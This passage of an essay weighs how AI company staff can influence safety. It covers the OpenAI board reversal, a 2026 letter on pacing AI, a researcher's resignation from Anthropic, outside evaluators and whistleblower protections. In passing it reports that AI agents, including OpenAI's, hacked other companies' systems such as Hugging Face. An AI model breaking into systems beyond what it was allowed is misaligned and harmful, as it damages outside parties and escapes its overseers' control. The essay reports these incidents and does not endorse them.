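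By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and only one of those four directors kept a seat on the new board.

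The staff had several reasons to sign. The board had barely explained itself, many of them admired Altman, and the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have been right to oppose the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about safety, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

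Whether or not they were right, the staff took only a weekend to overrule a board that was acting on its own judgement. Their threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and another employer was ready to take them all. Few safety campaigns inside a company will have either advantage. An applicant who takes comfort from a board's power to stop training should ask what the staff would do if it tried. If most of the staff's wealth were in shares and the directors couldn't reveal the dangerous test result behind their decision, the staff could overrule that board too.

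### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 names within a few days.

Signing was much less risky than it had been at Google in 2018, because senior executives also signed and the signers didn't ask any employer to give anything up. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than the letter and wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

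Schulman also said the statement would help create common knowledge. A thousand employees may each be worried without knowing that the others are, and may keep quiet for fear of being the only one. Once their names are on a public list, they and their managers can see who is worried. That makes it less risky for the next person to object, even if the letter changes no policy.

### Coxon, his colleagues and Benton

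Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of seven posts. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

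Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it doesn't make him better informed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was predicting that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners, whereas Rotblat left because of something that had already happened.

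His colleagues gave his claims much of the credibility he lacked. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic and had been there longer than he had, publicly confirmed some of his claims and kept their jobs. Nolan reported that Marks wrote in a personal capacity.

By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and another Anthropic researcher's in February 2026 about 1 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's warning. That is plausible, but Coxon's resignation also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and came shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

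Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned, and says the resignation only made him explain himself sooner. He shares Coxon's fears but chose a different response. He thinks that even holding progress at its present pace could be worthwhile, but that companies lack the political support and legal protection to do it, since an agreement to hold back together could break competition law. He doubts that political support can develop while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. At METR, he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit their safety frameworks to outside assessment against minimum standards.

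### What changed afterwards

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. In it, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted this, since Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

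On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and one page long. In mid-October, a METR team began work inside Anthropic, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced, and published its first findings three weeks later.

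| What changed in autumn 2026 | Reason to credit employees | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators | The promise came four days after Coxon resigned, and Amodei's plan borrows the July letter's title | Amodei gives other reasons, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Six companies signed the White House accord | It asks for the kind of outside checks Benton wanted | It followed a summer of security failures and binds nobody |
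| Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development | He announced it in response to Coxon | He was already drafting one, according to paddo |
| Anthropic delayed its next large training run by six weeks | Current and former staff had criticised the race in public | Amodei said no particular incident prompted it, and outside critics had attacked the company too |

The summer's accidents probably prompted both Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan. Coxon told Mills that the accidents had made the danger evident, and Amodei cites the worst of them, so he may not have been responding to Coxon. Four days is also a short time to devise and agree on a three-step plan, which suggests that Anthropic had been working on it before Coxon left. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the plan, and it made silence more awkward.

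The July letter is more likely to have shaped the plan. Because of it, executives could already support slowing down in public, and Amodei linked to it. But the letter's main request, made to the US government, was for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI, which is much more than a voluntary accord between companies.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he did not adopt Coxon's remedy, and he wrote in his September essay that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the more basic objection that the industry should not be left to police itself. The companies have so far agreed to let outsiders watch,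 which is closer to what Benton asked for, but they still decide for themselves when to stop.

It is too early to say what Benton's move has achieved. METR had worked with Anthropic for about a year before he joined, and would have hired someone else if he hadn't taken the job. His contribution is whatever he notices that another evaluator would miss. That may be a lot, because he knows how Anthropic's safety team works.

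### Staying or leaving

An employee who stays can see unreleased models, object before a decision becomes final and fix some problems herself. Someone who leaves can speak more freely, and outsiders have less reason to suspect her motives. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained the loudest.

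A frontier company could lose its most worried staff in the same way. In an invented example, ten people discuss whether to release a model, four of them are worried, and the company delays a release if at least three object. If one worried person resigns and someone less concerned takes the seat, the remaining three are still enough to delay a release. If a second resigns and is also replaced by someone less concerned, the company stops delaying releases. The effect of a resignation therefore depends on how many worried people have already left. If the company required five objectors, all four could stay for years without delaying a release.

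The engineer can find out which of these is closer to the truth by looking at what happened to earlier objections. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company understood the danger and spoke up in time, but still failed. Hirschman also thought people complain more effectively when they can credibly leave. An employee whose manager knows she has savings and another offer may get further than one who plainly can't afford to leave.

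Whether to leave also depends on the role. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he took some labour away from the race, even if a replacement soon arrived. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer, and the company would lose that if he left. Coxon could therefore be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agree completely about the danger. Someone whose own work does not reduce risk gives up little by resigning in protest, but someone with a large d (the reduction in risk from her own work) should resign only if she expects the protest to achieve a great deal.

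It is also hard to resign in protest twice. Coxon had no particular broken promise to report, so he used his resignation to give a general warning. If he had waited for a broken promise, he might have had stronger evidence, but he would also have had shares to lose and might have grown used to the company. The colleagues who backed him can still report what happens next. A warning from someone who leaves and confirmation from people who stay may achieve more together than either would alone. Before she resigns, the engineer can ask trusted colleagues whether they would confirm what she plans to say.

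Working as an evaluator with access similar to an employee's is a third option, since evaluators can see inside the company without owning its shares. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, so a former employee might have to sell hers first. Evaluators also accept limits, such as the company's right to redact their reports. If a METR evaluator broke that agreement, everyone at METR would probably lose access.

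### What the law protects

Most employees sign a confidentiality agreement, and an employer can sue someone who reveals trade secrets, even if that person meant well. An employee who thinks her company is reckless usually can't publish the test results that led her to think so. She can generally state her opinion, unless she has signed a promise never to criticise the company, such as the one OpenAI used until 2024.

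Whistleblower laws make exceptions to these limits, but mostly for reports of illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that this leaves out many of the risks that worried them, which were not yet illegal. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they asked for protection from retaliation. They wanted companies to allow criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

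California closed part of the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and keep the person who made the report informed about the company's response.

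The protection is limited in two ways and would have helped Coxon little. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher probably qualifies and the sales manager probably doesn't, but a court might have to decide whether the engineer who trains models to follow instructions does. The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not posts on social media.

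Other laws depend on where she works and what she reports:

| Law | What it can protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee's report of a suspected breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager | The danger itself may be legal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Reports of suspected fraud against shareholders, at companies listed on a stock market | Safety matters only if the company misled investors about it |
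| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law | It doesn't cover journalists or the public |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Reports of breaches of the AI Act, and public disclosure in some urgent cases | The conduct has to fall under EU rules |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken | Stricter tests apply to going public |

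The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became relevant to Anthropic's staff when the company went public in November. According to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor would therefore struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the general danger. But an employee who knew that the company had given investors false information about a particular safeguard might now be protected by the Act for reporting it.

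In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect staff who report AI dangers as well as breaches of the law, and would stop employers from making them waive those rights. The engineer should check whether it has passed before she relies on narrower protections.

Even a strong law usually helps only after she has been harmed. It may let her recover back pay a year or two after she loses her job, but it can't restore her access to the models or make former colleagues trust her. She should talk to an employment lawyer who doesn't work for the company before she reports anything, and especially before she copies a document, because taking files can make her lose the protection she would have had if she had reported orally. The best time for that conversation is before she signs the contract, when she can still ask the company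 to change it.
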